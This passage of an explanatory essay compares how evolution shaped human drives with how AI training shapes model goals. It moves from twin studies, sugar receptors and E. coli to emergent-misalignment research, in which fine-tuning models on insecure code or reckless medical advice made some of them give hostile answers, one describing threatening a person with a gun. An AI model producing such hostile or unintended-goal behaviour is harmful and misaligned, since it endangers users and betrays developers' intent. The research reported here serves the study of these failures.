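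These invented numbers are close to typical results. Twin studies of personality usually put heritability at around 40 to 50% and find that growing up in the same home has little effect. There are fewer studies of values, and their estimates vary more, but they generally find some genetic influence too. For example, genetic differences seem to explain little about which religion people belong to, but more about how devout they are as adults. A woman may inherit a tendency to be devout and learn from her family whether to be Christian or Muslim.

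Heritability doesn't measure how inborn a trait is, as the case of sweetness showed, and a highly heritable trait can still change with the environment. Height is highly heritable, yet people in many countries became much taller during the twentieth century because they ate better and had fewer infections.

A heritability estimate from within one country also can't explain a difference between countries. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in a rich field and a poor one, genes may explain most of the differences among plants within each field, while the soil explains the difference between the fields. Similarly, patience could be strongly heritable in both Western Europe and South America, and the gap between them could still come entirely from differences in schools, banks or price stability.

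Some of the differences that twin studies count as genetic develop through experience. A girl whose genes make her slightly more curious than her sister may read more, make friends with other readers and end up caring far more about learning, in large part because of those books and friends.

### Why the machinery is universal and the settings vary

Tooby and Cosmides argue that people should share their basic drives even though their genes differ. A complex mechanism needs many genes that work together, and sexual reproduction reshuffles genes in every generation. A parent who has the whole set can't reliably pass it on unless the other parent has it too, because each child gets only half of its genes from each parent.

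Suppose a drive works only in people who have the right variant of each of 20 genes. If each variant is present in half the population and they are inherited independently, the chance that someone has all 20 is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If each variant is present in 90% of people, the chance is still only 12%. At 99%, it rises to 82%. So the drive can be common only if nearly everyone has each variant.

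Selection could build such a drive only gradually. A new variant that helps only in combination with 19 others is useless while the others are rare. Each addition has to be useful with what most people already have, and has to become common before later additions can depend on it. As a result, almost the whole species has the finished mechanism.

This restriction doesn't apply to genes that change the size or strength of a working mechanism. Everyone has a stomach, but stomachs vary in size. Nearly everyone enjoys sweetness, though people differ in how much sugar they like. If a child inherits a slightly stronger liking from one parent and a slightly weaker one from the other, the mechanism still works.

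The argument allows for more than one complex design in a species, as long as everyone carries the genes for all of them and a simple switch selects between them. Men and women have different reproductive organs, but they share nearly all their genes, and a single gene on the Y chromosome normally starts male development. A similar switch could in principle produce two types of personality.

A more serious limitation is that the argument applies only to inherited mechanisms and can't show which human traits are inherited. People in every known society cook, but nobody thinks there is a set of genes for cooking. People learn it because it is useful everywhere.

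A mechanism that everyone shares can also make people's values differ. As a speculative example, suppose everyone evolved to value loyalty to the group more if they grew up in dangerous times. Children raised during a war would then value loyalty more than children raised in peace, even with no genetic difference between them.

### Why selection hasn't removed the differences

If one setting of a drive had always been best, selection should have made it nearly universal. Genetic differences persist partly because mutation keeps creating new ones. Every child has several dozen mutations that neither parent had. Most have little or no effect, but thousands of genes may influence a trait such as anxiety, so some new mutations will affect it. If their effects are small, selection removes them slowly.

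The best level of a trait can also change. Bold foragers might find better land in one generation and die of thirst in the next. If boldness helps in some places and decades and harms in others, neither bold nor cautious people will completely replace the other.

In other cases, a type does well because it is rare. Suppose people compete in pairs for food worth 4 units. Fighters always fight, while peaceful people share with each other and give way to fighters. When two fighters meet, one gets the food and the other suffers an injury that costs 10 units, so on average each loses 3. The average results depend on how common fighters are:

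| Fighters in the population | Average for a fighter | Average for a peaceful person |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 70% | −0.9 | 0.6 |

Fighters do better the rarer they are, so selection would keep them at about 40% of the population. But the same balance could arise if every person fought 40% of the time, so an advantage to being rare doesn't prove that people are born different.

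Mutation is the more natural explanation for traits that are harmful almost everywhere, such as poor eyesight. Changing conditions and the advantages of being rare fit traits better when either extreme has benefits, as with willingness to take risks. Some differences may also have survived because they never much affected how many descendants people left.

### What each life adds

Genes can build reward circuitry, the brain systems that make some experiences reinforcing and so steer what a person learns to want. No genome could contain instructions for wanting to play the violin or support a particular football club. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) uses Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for inherited mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal that dislikes bitterness spits out a bitter, poisonous berry before the poison can kill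 it.

Pope's distinction between what evolution shapes and what people learn during their lives also helps explain why their values differ. If we knew everything about someone's brain at birth and their life since then, knowing how the brain evolved wouldn't help us predict their values any better.

Someone who grew up with a dog they loved probably wouldn't want a future without dogs. Company, touch and play were rewarding, and the dog provided them, so this attachment doesn't require a gene for loving dogs. A neighbour with very similar circuitry may have got the same rewards from a football team and care little about dogs.

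The circuitry still limits which values someone can learn from experience. If a snake had human intelligence and grew up in a human family, it would probably learn very different values from its siblings, even with the same schooling, because praise and hugs might mean nothing to it.

People can learn to value only what they can think about. Nobody in the distant past had the idea of inclusive fitness, so nobody valued it more than anybody else did. Selection can't favour a trait that doesn't vary, which is another reason it never produced people who wanted fitness for its own sake.

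Learned values can even oppose the reward that helped create them. Most people would refuse to press a button that stimulated their reward circuitry as much as possible but killed someone they love. They learned to love that person partly because being together was rewarding, but they now care about the person, not just the reward.

A few people devote their careers to what will happen thousands of years from now. They could learn this aim only because earlier generations developed the idea of a long future and passed it on.

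### How quickly culture can change values

Culture can change what people learn to value much faster than selection can change their genes. The Aztecs sacrificed captives to their gods in public ceremonies, and many Aztecs presumably thought this was right. We have no reason to think their reward circuitry differed much from ours.

Some people conclude that culture now sets almost all human values and that DNA has only a minor role. They argue that culture has shaped human behaviour for around a million years and is the main reason for our success compared with other animals. Values used to change slowly only because everything else did. Over the last century and a half, the world economy has doubled roughly every twenty years, and youth movements have repeatedly changed their parents' morals.

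Most people approve of these changes and credit them to better moral reasoning. The argument's supporters reply that nobody can name arguments that both changed people's minds and would have persuaded their ancestors. If the changes were mostly drift, our descendants' values may seem as alien to us as the Aztecs' values do.

Countries account for only a small part of the variation in preferences in the surveys, but culture may account for more, because people in the same country can belong to different cultures. A devout farmer and an atheist programmer in one country may have learned their values from very different communities, and the surveys count the differences between them as variation within a country. A survey from a single year also can't detect a change that affects every country equally. Twin studies have a similar limitation, because twins grow up in the same decade.

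Agreement between countries is a better objection. If culture could teach people to value anything, we would expect national rankings to differ more than Schwartz and Bardi found. Their explanation, that every culture has to make cooperation possible, partly answers this objection. Research cited in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* also weakens it. The research found that values of tolerance and self-expression have diverged around the world, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, while countries near one another have become more alike.

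Behaviour can change rapidly. Birth rates, for example, fell too fast for genetic change to explain, though wealth, schooling and contraception changed along with values.

### When do people depart from fitness in the same way?

The evidence suggests that people depart from genetic fitness in the same way when the departure comes from an inherited drive and they all live in new conditions where that drive no longer produces its old result. They probably differ in how they depart from it when they are pursuing aims learned from their own lives and communities.

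Applied to the three main examples, the rule gives these predictions:

| Example | Inherited drive | New conditions | Learned part | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Liking for sweet tastes | Cheap sugar and sweeteners in most places | Favourite foods and drinks | Mostly shared |
| Contraception | Sexual desire and attachment to infants | Reliable contraception in most countries | How many children to want | Partly shared |
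| Status | Wish for respect | Careers and communities that vary widely | What to seek respect for | Shared drive, individual aims |

The taste for sweetness fits this rule well. Newborns react to sugar before they can have learned much, and people buy sweet drinks in nearly every country where shops sell them. But people inherit this drive in different strengths, so they may differ even under the same conditions. The rule is therefore more accurate about whether people have a drive than about how strong it is.

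Contraception is a mixed case, because people share the drives involved but learn how many children to want from the community and decade they live in. Where women have less access to contraception, sex leads to births more often, so the part of the departure from genetic fitness that comes from shared drives should be smaller.

The rule correctly predicts that people with the same drive for status will have different goals. But predicting which of them will leave more descendants also requires knowing what their communities admire.

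These three examples suggested the rule, so they can't also test it. Migration is a better test. If the rule is right, migrants' grandchildren should still enjoy sweetness but want about as many children as other people in their new country do. Studies of migrants generally find that family sizes move towards those of the new country over a generation or two. This evidence is imperfect because people who migrate may already differ from those who stay at home.

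A new product could also test the rule. If someone invents a cheap product that satisfies an inherited drive without the benefit the drive used to bring, the rule predicts that people in very different cultures will take it up. If only one culture did, even though others could easily get it, the rule would have failed.

Anyone running such a test has to decide in advance how broadly to describe people's goals. Almost any two people share a goal if it is described broadly enough, and no two do if it is described narrowly enough. Someone who chose the description after seeing the results could therefore make the rule fit any case.

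It is also often hard to tell whether people inherited an aim or learned it. Benevolence ranks first among values in most nations, which could reflect inherited affection for the people close to us, lessons that every society has to teach, or both. Experiments with newborns can help show whether a liking for sweetness is inherited, but they can't do the same for values like justice or tradition, which newborns are too young to hold.

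The rule is weakest where people everywhere learn the same thing, and money is the best example. No gene can make people want banknotes, but nearly everyone in a modern economy learns to want them because money helps satisfy almost every drive. A shopkeeper in Lagos and a student in Seoul both want money, though they would probably spend it on different things. A learned aim can therefore be as widely shared as an inherited one if everyone's surroundings teach it. If culture does set most values, how much people's values overlap will depend largely on how similar their cultures are, and a preference for small families could spread worldwide without any inherited drive for them.

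## Does humanity count as one training run or as billions?

A training run is one complete process of training a model from its starting weights, and copies or light modifications of the finished model belong to the same run. Nearly all of the roughly eight billion people alive like sweet things. If each person corresponds to a separate run, this drive turned up in billions of runs, but if the whole species corresponds to a single run, it turned up only once.

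### Four ways to match biology to AI

People who compare evolution with AI training have matched the two in at least four ways:

| One run is | The developer's role belongs to | People are | What people's shared drives suggest about separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evolution of the human species | Natural selection | Slightly altered copies of one model | Almost nothing, because there is only one run |
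| One person's lifetime | Evolution, which set the brain's layout and rewards | Billions of models with the same design and reward | Models with the same design and reward would share basic drives and differ in their particular aims |
| The evolution of any one species | Natural selection, in many different surroundings | The result of one run among many | Little, until we look at other species |
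| The breeding of a domestic animal | The breeder | The developers, not the models | Models would share whatever their developers all reward |

Most AI safety arguments about sweetness and contraception treat the human species as one training run. Under some simplifying assumptions, many small random changes followed by selection move a population in roughly the direction that gradient descent would, though critics suspect that these assumptions leave out most of real evolution. People also have nearly identical genomes, so on this view your neighbour is like a slightly adjusted copy of the same model.

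Pope thinks no sane developer would train a model the way evolution produced people. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection changes the mix of genes once. A developer who copied this would use billions of times more computation on an inner learning process than on the outer one, and then delete what the inner process had learned. Researchers have tried much milder versions. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process, and a later study got about the same performance after removing nearly all of it.

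Pope prefers to treat each lifetime as a training run, because a brain learns during life much as a network learns in training. Lifetimes also supply far more evidence, because we can watch billions of people learn and run experiments on them, while human evolution happened once and left few records. When predicting what AI models will value, one supporter of this view gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to evolution. He later moved much of the weight to experiments on neural networks.

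A thought experiment illustrates what this matching predicts. Imagine a designer on the African savannah 100,000 years ago who wants people to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a brain that learns and a set of inborn rewards, including one for eating sugar and another for exploring. She tests the design, fixes some faults and then leaves people alone. If she came back today, she would find people exploring imaginary worlds on screens at home and taking drugs to weaken the hunger she gave them. Some would refuse to walk under ladders out of superstition. She would have foreseen very little of this, even though she chose every reward herself.

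Some human departures from genetic fitness are shared by nearly everyone, such as a liking for ice cream, while others, such as a particular tattoo or superstition, belong to one person or one town. If each person is compared to a training run, this suggests that developers who used the same design and rewards in many runs would get some unintended goals in common and others peculiar to each run.

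Lifetimes are not independent, though, because people learn from their parents, teachers and friends. Pope himself emphasizes how much passes between generations. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. Eight billion people who have learned from one another therefore count as far fewer than eight billion independent trials. If they all want money, that may be because the idea of money spread, not because each would have come to want it alone.

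The comparison with selective breeding avoids a different problem with the human analogy, which is that nobody chose the rewards in the human brain. Some of those rewards are unhelpful, since cheating to win or humiliating somebody can feel good. A breeder's control is closer to a developer's, because the breeder chooses which animals reproduce and where they live. Supporters of this comparison find dogs fairly encouraging, since most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked and the main exceptions were bred for aggression. But they worry that dogs with superhuman intelligence might replace us with ideal owners who never tire of throwing a ball.

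Breeding also suggests why models might have the same goals even if training does not naturally lead to them. Two breeders who both want a calm family pet will tend to produce similar dogs. If one wants a guard dog instead, their dogs will differ. We can't learn much from either outcome about what selection would do by itself.

Developers can also copy one another, which species mostly can't. A bird that would benefit from a mammal's taste for sugar has to evolve its own. An AI company can read a competitor's papers, hire its engineers and train on much of the same public text. A method that produces a bad goal could therefore spread through the industry before anyone noticed the goal.

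Different comparisons suit different purposes. If one company trains the same design twice with the same rewards, the two runs can reasonably be compared to two human lifetimes. Runs by two companies with different designs and rewards are more like two species, or the work of two breeders. A million users who talk to copies of one model are dealing with a single run, so it would be a mistake to count the copies as a million separate models that all agree.

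### What one species can't tell us

The earlier formula divided departures from fitness into a part that people share and a part that varies between them. To say anything about other runs, we have to divide the shared part again:

departure = average over all possible runs + luck of this run + individual difference.

Suppose the human average for some departure from genetic fitness is 5. Perhaps every run gives about 5, and luck contributed nothing. Perhaps the average over all runs is zero, and ours happened to give 5. Or perhaps most runs give 8, and ours was unusually mild. A survey of people would look the same in all three cases, because with one species we can measure only the sum of the average over all runs and the luck of our own run. We can use the spread between people to estimate the third term, which is how much individuals differ from the human average.

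Asking more people would show more precisely that the sum is 5, but not how to divide it. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2, a sample of 100 people gives the human average to within about 0.2, and a million gives it to within 0.002.

Other lineages, or lines of descent, can help. In this invented example, humans score 5 in both columns:

| Lineage | If the goal repeats | If the goal was luck |
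|---|---|---|
| Humans | 5 | 5 |
| Second lineage | 4 | −6 |
| Third lineage | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth lineage | 5 | −1 |
| Average | 5 | 0 |

We can also estimate how much each extra lineage is worth. Suppose that before seeing any data we expect the average over all runs to be near zero, and suppose that luck typically moves a run about as far as that average might plausibly lie from zero. If both follow bell curves, and we have seen k independent lineages with an average score of 5, the best guess for the average over all runs is

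5 × k / (k + 1).

For an average score of 5, the guess is 2.5 with one lineage, 3.3 with two and 4.5 with nine. The 2.5 depends as much on the assumption about luck as on the data. If luck were typically three times as large, the guess from one lineage would be only 0.5.

In the three-part model, if each lifetime is a run, then 5 is already an average over billions of runs, and the differences between people are the luck. This seems to show that the result would repeat, but only across runs with a human brain and human rewards. That average is useful for predicting what another human would want, or perhaps a second model trained in the same way as the first. A developer who uses other rewards can't learn from it what to expect.

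### Losing sweetness and getting it back

The liking for sugar is a good test, because biologists know which genes it depends on and have looked at them in many animals.

Cats can't taste sugar because they make only one of the sweet receptor's two proteins normally. *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) reports that the gene for the other protein is missing 247 base pairs. The deletion shifts how a cell reads the rest of the gene, so it soon reaches a stop signal. Six unrelated pet cats, a tiger and a cheetah all had the same deletion, while the dog version of the gene looks intact. In a choice test described in *Cats and Carbohydrates*, cats could not distinguish sugar water from plain water, and lions showed no preference for any sweetener.

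Tigers, cheetahs and pet cats should probably count as one case, not three. Separate accidents are unlikely to have removed exactly the same stretch of DNA, so these species must have inherited the deletion from a common ancestor. The essay *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* makes the same point about hooves. All hoofed animals inherited their hooves from one ancestor, so the number of hoofed species is not evidence that hooves would evolve repeatedly. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same feature, is much better evidence that a feature would evolve again.

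Several lineages of meat-eating mammals have also lost the working gene for sweet taste independently, through different mutations, according to *A Matter of Taste*. *From the ultrasonic to the infrared* reports that researchers sequenced part of the gene in 42 bat species and found it intact in every species except three vampire bats. An animal that lives on blood or meat gains little from tasting sugar, so selection no longer removes mutations that break the receptor. Diet doesn't fully explain the loss, though, because ferrets and Canadian otters eat meat and still have an intact gene.

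Birds lost the same gene long ago. *The avian taste system* suggests that their dinosaur ancestors ate meat and had no need for it. Yet hummingbirds live mainly on nectar and strongly prefer sugar water to plain water. Baldwin, Toda and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of sweet taste perception in hummingbirds*, found that hummingbirds detect sugar with a related receptor, which in most vertebrates detects amino acids, the savoury taste of meat. This receptor doesn't respond to sugar in chickens or in the insect-eating swifts that are the hummingbirds' closest relatives. The researchers built receptors that were part chicken and part hummingbird, and found 19 changes in one of the proteins that together were enough to produce a response to sugar. Smaller sets of those changes did not produce the same response.

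Songbirds seem to have evolved the ability to taste sugar separately from hummingbirds. The savoury receptor also has two proteins, and *Synergism, Bifunctionality, and the Evolution of a Gradual Sensory Trade-off* (Cockburn, Ko and colleagues, 2022) reports that the sugar-binding part changed in one protein in hummingbirds and in the other in songbirds. Cockburn and colleagues also reconstructed ancient receptors. The receptor of the common ancestor of hummingbirds and swifts responded only to amino acids, while that of the ancestor of all living hummingbirds responded strongly to sugar.

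A liking for sugar has come back at least twice in birds that had lost the original means of tasting it. This recurrence is hard to explain if the human liking was mere luck. It also shows that the average over all possible runs depends on the conditions, which the three-part model leaves out. Lineages that feed on nectar or fruit tend to like sugar and strict meat-eaters tend not to, so an average over both groups would not describe either one.

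Like people who drink diet cola, hummingbirds will drink a sweetener that gives them no energy. When Baldwin and colleagues offered them erythritol, they drank it as readily as sugar. They chose within about a quarter of a second, after three or four licks, too soon for their bodies to have detected any calories. Only three or four captive birds took part in each test, but wild hummingbirds in the mountains near Los Angeles behaved much the same way.

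However, the same sweeteners do not always fool both hummingbirds and people. Aspartame tastes sweet to us but does not activate the hummingbird receptor, and the birds much preferred real sugar to it. Sucralose does activate their receptor, but they shook their heads and refused to drink it, perhaps because it also activates a bitter receptor. These sweeteners, the best-known example of a human proxy detached from fitness, therefore fail on hummingbirds, which evolved the same liking for sweetness.

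The birds may differ more in what they experience. Cockburn and colleagues found that wild hummingbirds took long drinks of strong solutions of three amino acids that activate the same receptor as sugar, so sugar and these amino acids may taste the same to a hummingbird. We would call its drive a liking for sweetness because flowers mostly give it sugar. If we offered it other things, we might decide that this description was wrong.

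*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes a similar result for vision. An image-recognition network will usually agree with a person that an apple is an apple. But researchers can make tiny, deliberate changes to a picture that people don't notice but that cause the network to confidently give a wrong answer. So two systems can agree on nearly all ordinary inputs and still make different errors on artificial ones.

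### How separate are the lineages?

Mammals and birds inherited the same small family of taste receptors, and hummingbirds had a savoury receptor that a few dozen changes could turn into a sugar detector. Without that receptor, they might have found nectar some other way or never fed on it.

*Contingency*, an essay that applies this kind of reasoning to AI, uses trees to show how a feature can be repeatable and still depend on luck. Many separate groups of plants have evolved into trees, but all of them are vascular plants, whose internal tissue for carrying water apparently evolved only once, about 420 to 430 million years ago. Once that tissue existed, trees were very likely. We can't say that the tissue itself was very likely, and nothing like a tall plant existed for most of the history of life. The essay therefore recommends asking what a feature depends on, not just whether it was inevitable.

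How often a trait would evolve again depends on how it is defined. If a tree must have growth rings, then palms and tree ferns don't qualify, and trees depend on seeds, which evolved more recently. If any tall organism that lives on sunlight counts, the requirements are looser. The definition matters for goals too. A liking for something that indicates energy would probably recur in more lineages than a liking for sucrose, and a liking for ice cream would probably recur in very few.

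A feature that evolved many times is good evidence of a strong tendency, but a single origin is poor evidence that a feature arose by luck. For example, the first plants with water-carrying tissue may have spread so fast that they left no room for other plants to evolve it. As far as we know, the most distinctive human goals, such as keeping religious vows or caring about justice among strangers, also arose in only one lineage. They may have been a fluke, or any species that became clever and social enough might develop them, and one example doesn't help us decide which.

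More distant comparisons are better for this reason. Cockburn and colleagues mention that some ants respond more strongly to sugar when certain amino acids come with it, as hummingbird receptors do. The ants' sensors are not related to those of birds or mammals, so the response to sugar doesn't depend on the receptor family that people and hummingbirds share.

### Beetles on bottles

Mating cues can mislead animals, just as food cues can. In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported that male jewel beetles in Australia were trying to mate with short brown beer bottles, known as stubbies, that had rows of small glass bumps. Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males responded to the colour and to the way the bumps reflected light, since the females are brown and have a dimpled surface that reflects light similarly.

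Researchers tested male beetles' attraction to beer bottles by setting out four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) reports that two of the bottles attracted beetles within half an hour. Six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male stayed on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles were dry, so the beetles were not attracted by beer.

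This mistake can be fatal. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalls finding the remains of many beetles around the more attractive bottles, where ants had dragged the males off. A male who dies on a bottle has no more offspring, and one who spends the afternoon there misses any females nearby, so this is a much clearer case of lost fitness than drinking diet cola.

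He also told his interviewer that only males seem to make such errors. The usual explanation is that sperm takes little energy to produce, so a male loses little by occasionally mating with the wrong thing, whereas a female who wastes her eggs loses a great deal. If that is right, selection can leave a cue loose where mistakes do little harm, and the loose cue becomes dangerous only when somebody fills the landscape with objects that fit it.

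Insects that lay eggs on solar panels and small birds that feed young cuckoos make the same kind of error with quite different cues, so proxies that can fail are not unique to humans. We can't tell from these cases how common the failures are, because biologists publish the striking ones, not the cases where an animal ignored the false cue. The bottle story concerns one species in the jewel beetle family, which National Geographic's *Jewel beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* puts at about 15,000 species, some 1,500 of them in Australia.

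### Twelve populations of bacteria

Wild lineages differ in their ancestors, surroundings and history, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference between them is due to chance. A laboratory can keep the ancestor and surroundings the same. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Every day, his laboratory has moved each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose as food.

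All twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. They evolved to grow faster on glucose than their ancestor did, and their cells became larger. But the liquid also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use as food when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it and became far denser than the other eleven, which had been exposed to citrate for just as long.

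Someone who had seen only that one population would have found citrate eaters throughout the flask and might well have concluded that *E. coli* always evolves the ability to eat citrate in such a flask. We are in that position with any drive we can study only in humans. Even all twelve populations give only a rough estimate, since one success in twelve suggests a chance of about 8%, but the true chance could plausibly be anything from well under 1% to nearly 40%.

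Lenski's group had frozen samples of the bacteria, so they could thaw older ones and let them evolve again. Samples from the first 15,000 generations never produced citrate eaters in these tests, though some later ones did. The population had apparently picked up an earlier mutation that made the final step possible, and no other population is known to have had it.

The result also depended on what the conditions selected for. When other researchers selected *E. coli* directly for growth on citrate, they got citrate-eating bacteria within about 100 generations. Direct selection can therefore make an outcome routine that is rare when selection merely allows it. The same applies when an AI developer rewards a behaviour directly. It is harder to tell whether it applies to unintended goals, because developers do not know which of them their training rewards.

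### Would a second humanity have our values?

Some people use this kind of luck to argue against expecting an AI to acquire human values by going through a process like ours. Suppose we ran human evolution again under similar pressures. Species with many different sets of values might leave about the same number of descendants, so selection wouldn't choose between those values. Two such species might even behave similarly in ordinary life, but if one became powerful enough to remake the world, the other might find the result worthless. Evolution produced human values without aiming at them, so we have little reason to expect it to produce them again.

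The differences would also tend to grow, because people shape the environment their descendants live in. If one early population valued obedience slightly more than another, it might develop stricter chiefs, and obedient people would do even better under them.

The reply is that human values may be less delicate than this suggests. On one account, they come from several fairly simple rewards, and a person's final values are something like a bargain between the habits those rewards produced. If another version of you felt about spiders the way you feel about small furry animals, and vice versa, you would find some of their tastes revolting, but the two of you could get along. You might agree to fill one valley with rabbits and another with spiders.

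This is reasonable for a single swap, but a rerun of evolution would change many things at once, possibly including the willingness to bargain. The example also assumes that both versions have somewhere to go, and two species that wanted the same valley for different purposes would find it harder to coexist.

The evidence from hummingbirds and songbirds suggests that under similar pressures a second humanity would again like energy-rich food, and it would presumably want sex and care for its young. The evidence from the citrate eaters suggests that it might lack something we have, or have something we can't imagine, because of an accident thousands of generations earlier. So the argument that a second humanity might want different things is much weaker for basic drives than for the more elaborate values people build on them.

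Even a drive that recurs exactly may not benefit us. Robins and humans both feed their young, but robins don't feed human children. If a second humanity evolved to love its own children and friends, it would share our drives but not want the same outcome. Likewise, a process that made AI models care about their own kind would not make them care about people.

One proposal is to test the argument on a small scale by evolving simple simulated creatures twice and checking whether the first set would approve of the world the second set made. As the proposer acknowledged, creatures simple enough to simulate may not be able to approve of anything in the relevant sense.

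### What repeats across lineages

The most consistent result of the comparison is that all of these animals follow cues that once correlated with fitness, and none seems to pursue fitness itself. Even this pattern may not have evolved entirely independently in each group, because birds and mammals inherited the basic plan of their nervous systems from a common ancestor, and insects may have inherited some of it too.

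The cue an animal follows depends largely on the problem its ancestors had to solve. Different nectar feeders evolved a taste for sugar through different genetic changes, and several kinds of meat-eater lost the ability to taste it. The errors these cues cause are much less consistent across species. Erythritol appeals to both people and hummingbirds, sucralose appeals to people but not hummingbirds, and beer bottles attract one kind of beetle. So if we know that an animal follows a proxy, we know that something could mislead it, but we usually can't predict what.

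For AI, this suggests that separately trained models would be most likely to share a proxy when their developers set them similar problems and reward similar things. Models could also share a proxy because one company copied another. A biologist would not count that as convergence, and it would be little evidence of what training produces in general. But a bad goal shared by two models would be just as dangerous either way.

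## Do neural networks trained alike learn the same wrong goals?

Researchers can't rerun human evolution, but they can retrain a neural network and compare the results. The cleanest method is to keep the design and data the same and change only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. If networks learn the same wrong goal under nearly every seed, that goal probably depends little on chance.

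AI systems can differ at three levels. One model may respond differently to the same task on two attempts. Two variants of one training run may differ because developers modified the finished model in different ways. Two models from separate runs may differ in everything they learned. Testing whether separately trained models would share misaligned goals requires comparing separate runs, but most experiments compare attempts or variants because training a large model from scratch is so expensive.

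### Insecure code and reckless medical advice

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began giving hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 openly available models from four families. They fine-tuned each of the 12 on insecure code with two random seeds, and on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described threatening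 the person with a gun.

Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10, with 10 for a fully aligned answer. This table gives the number of points by which a model did worse after insecure code than after secure code, with an asterisk where the difference was statistically significant:

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
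| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The same training data made two models reliably worse and had an uncertain effect on three. The other seven showed no significant misalignment under either seed.

The seed mattered less than a count of significant results suggests. The three models with inconsistent results got worse under both seeds, but for each, one of the two changes was too small to be significant. Changing the seed moved a model's result by 0.19 to 1.36 points, while the averages for these five models ranged from 0.67 to 3.74. The choice of model therefore mattered more than the seed, although two seeds per model are very few. Larger models tended to get worse by more, with a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the size of the effect.

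Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a much more uniform effect, making all 12 models significantly misaligned. But many of the test sentences concern harm and safety, so this training taught something close to what the test measured. Schreiber and Goldstein also tested truthfulness about other subjects, and only seven of the 12 models became less truthful. All the models learned what the examples taught directly, but they differed in how far they generalized it to other subjects.

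The length of training also matters. In five of the seven cases where insecure code caused misalignment, the researchers could have avoided it by stopping training early, while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill they were teaching. Two companies that start with the same model and data could therefore get different results if one trains for longer.

Models with similar overall rates of misalignment can misbehave in very different ways. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, which tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight open models after fine-tuning on 13 data sets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment after fine-tuning is also highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. What had looked like a quick cure mostly disappeared once they controlled for response length.

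### How much depends on the starting model?

Variants of one model start with the same weights, so we might expect them to go wrong through the same parts of the network. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* by fine-tuning three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They then looked for the attention heads (components that carry information between words) that did most to push the model towards misaligned answers.

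Three of the 368 candidate attention heads were among the top five in all three variants. If each top five had been chosen at random, the expected number of shared heads would be less than 0.001. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each variant's top five heads with what the original model would have produced, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical variant, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing randomly chosen heads had much less effect. The test used only nine prompts, but the variants seem to produce their bad answers partly through the same heads.

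Models from separate training runs may behave alike but work differently inside. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compared versions of a very small language model that differed only in their starting weights. During training, they improved in similar ways at working out the meaning of ambiguous words, but the attention heads that mattered most for this were in different layers. A method for finding a fault inside one model might therefore fail on another model with the same fault.

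The starting model also affects which questions a variant will answer badly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a variant's alignment scores from the original model's internal activity, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning. They also varied the training schedule to look for a variant that learned the narrow task just as well but was better aligned in general, and found no strong example.

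In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a less dramatic explanation of why variants resemble one another. The more closely the original model associated a test question with the harmful training examples, the worse the fine-tuned model answered it. They found no general direction of misalignment, meaning a pattern of internal activity that would produce bad behaviour in every variant. If they are right, a fine-tuned model may have learned no new goal, only bad responses that spread to similar questions. This is compatible with the shared attention heads, since the same head can carry different information in different variants.

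But the starting model also changes during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge amount of text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, throughout this stage. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints from a single run more misaligned and others slightly safer, and that the effect changed direction repeatedly as pretraining went on.

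### One hundred copies of BERT

Long before emergent misalignment was discovered, language researchers noticed that networks can agree on familiar tests and disagree on new ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of a small final component and the order of the training examples.

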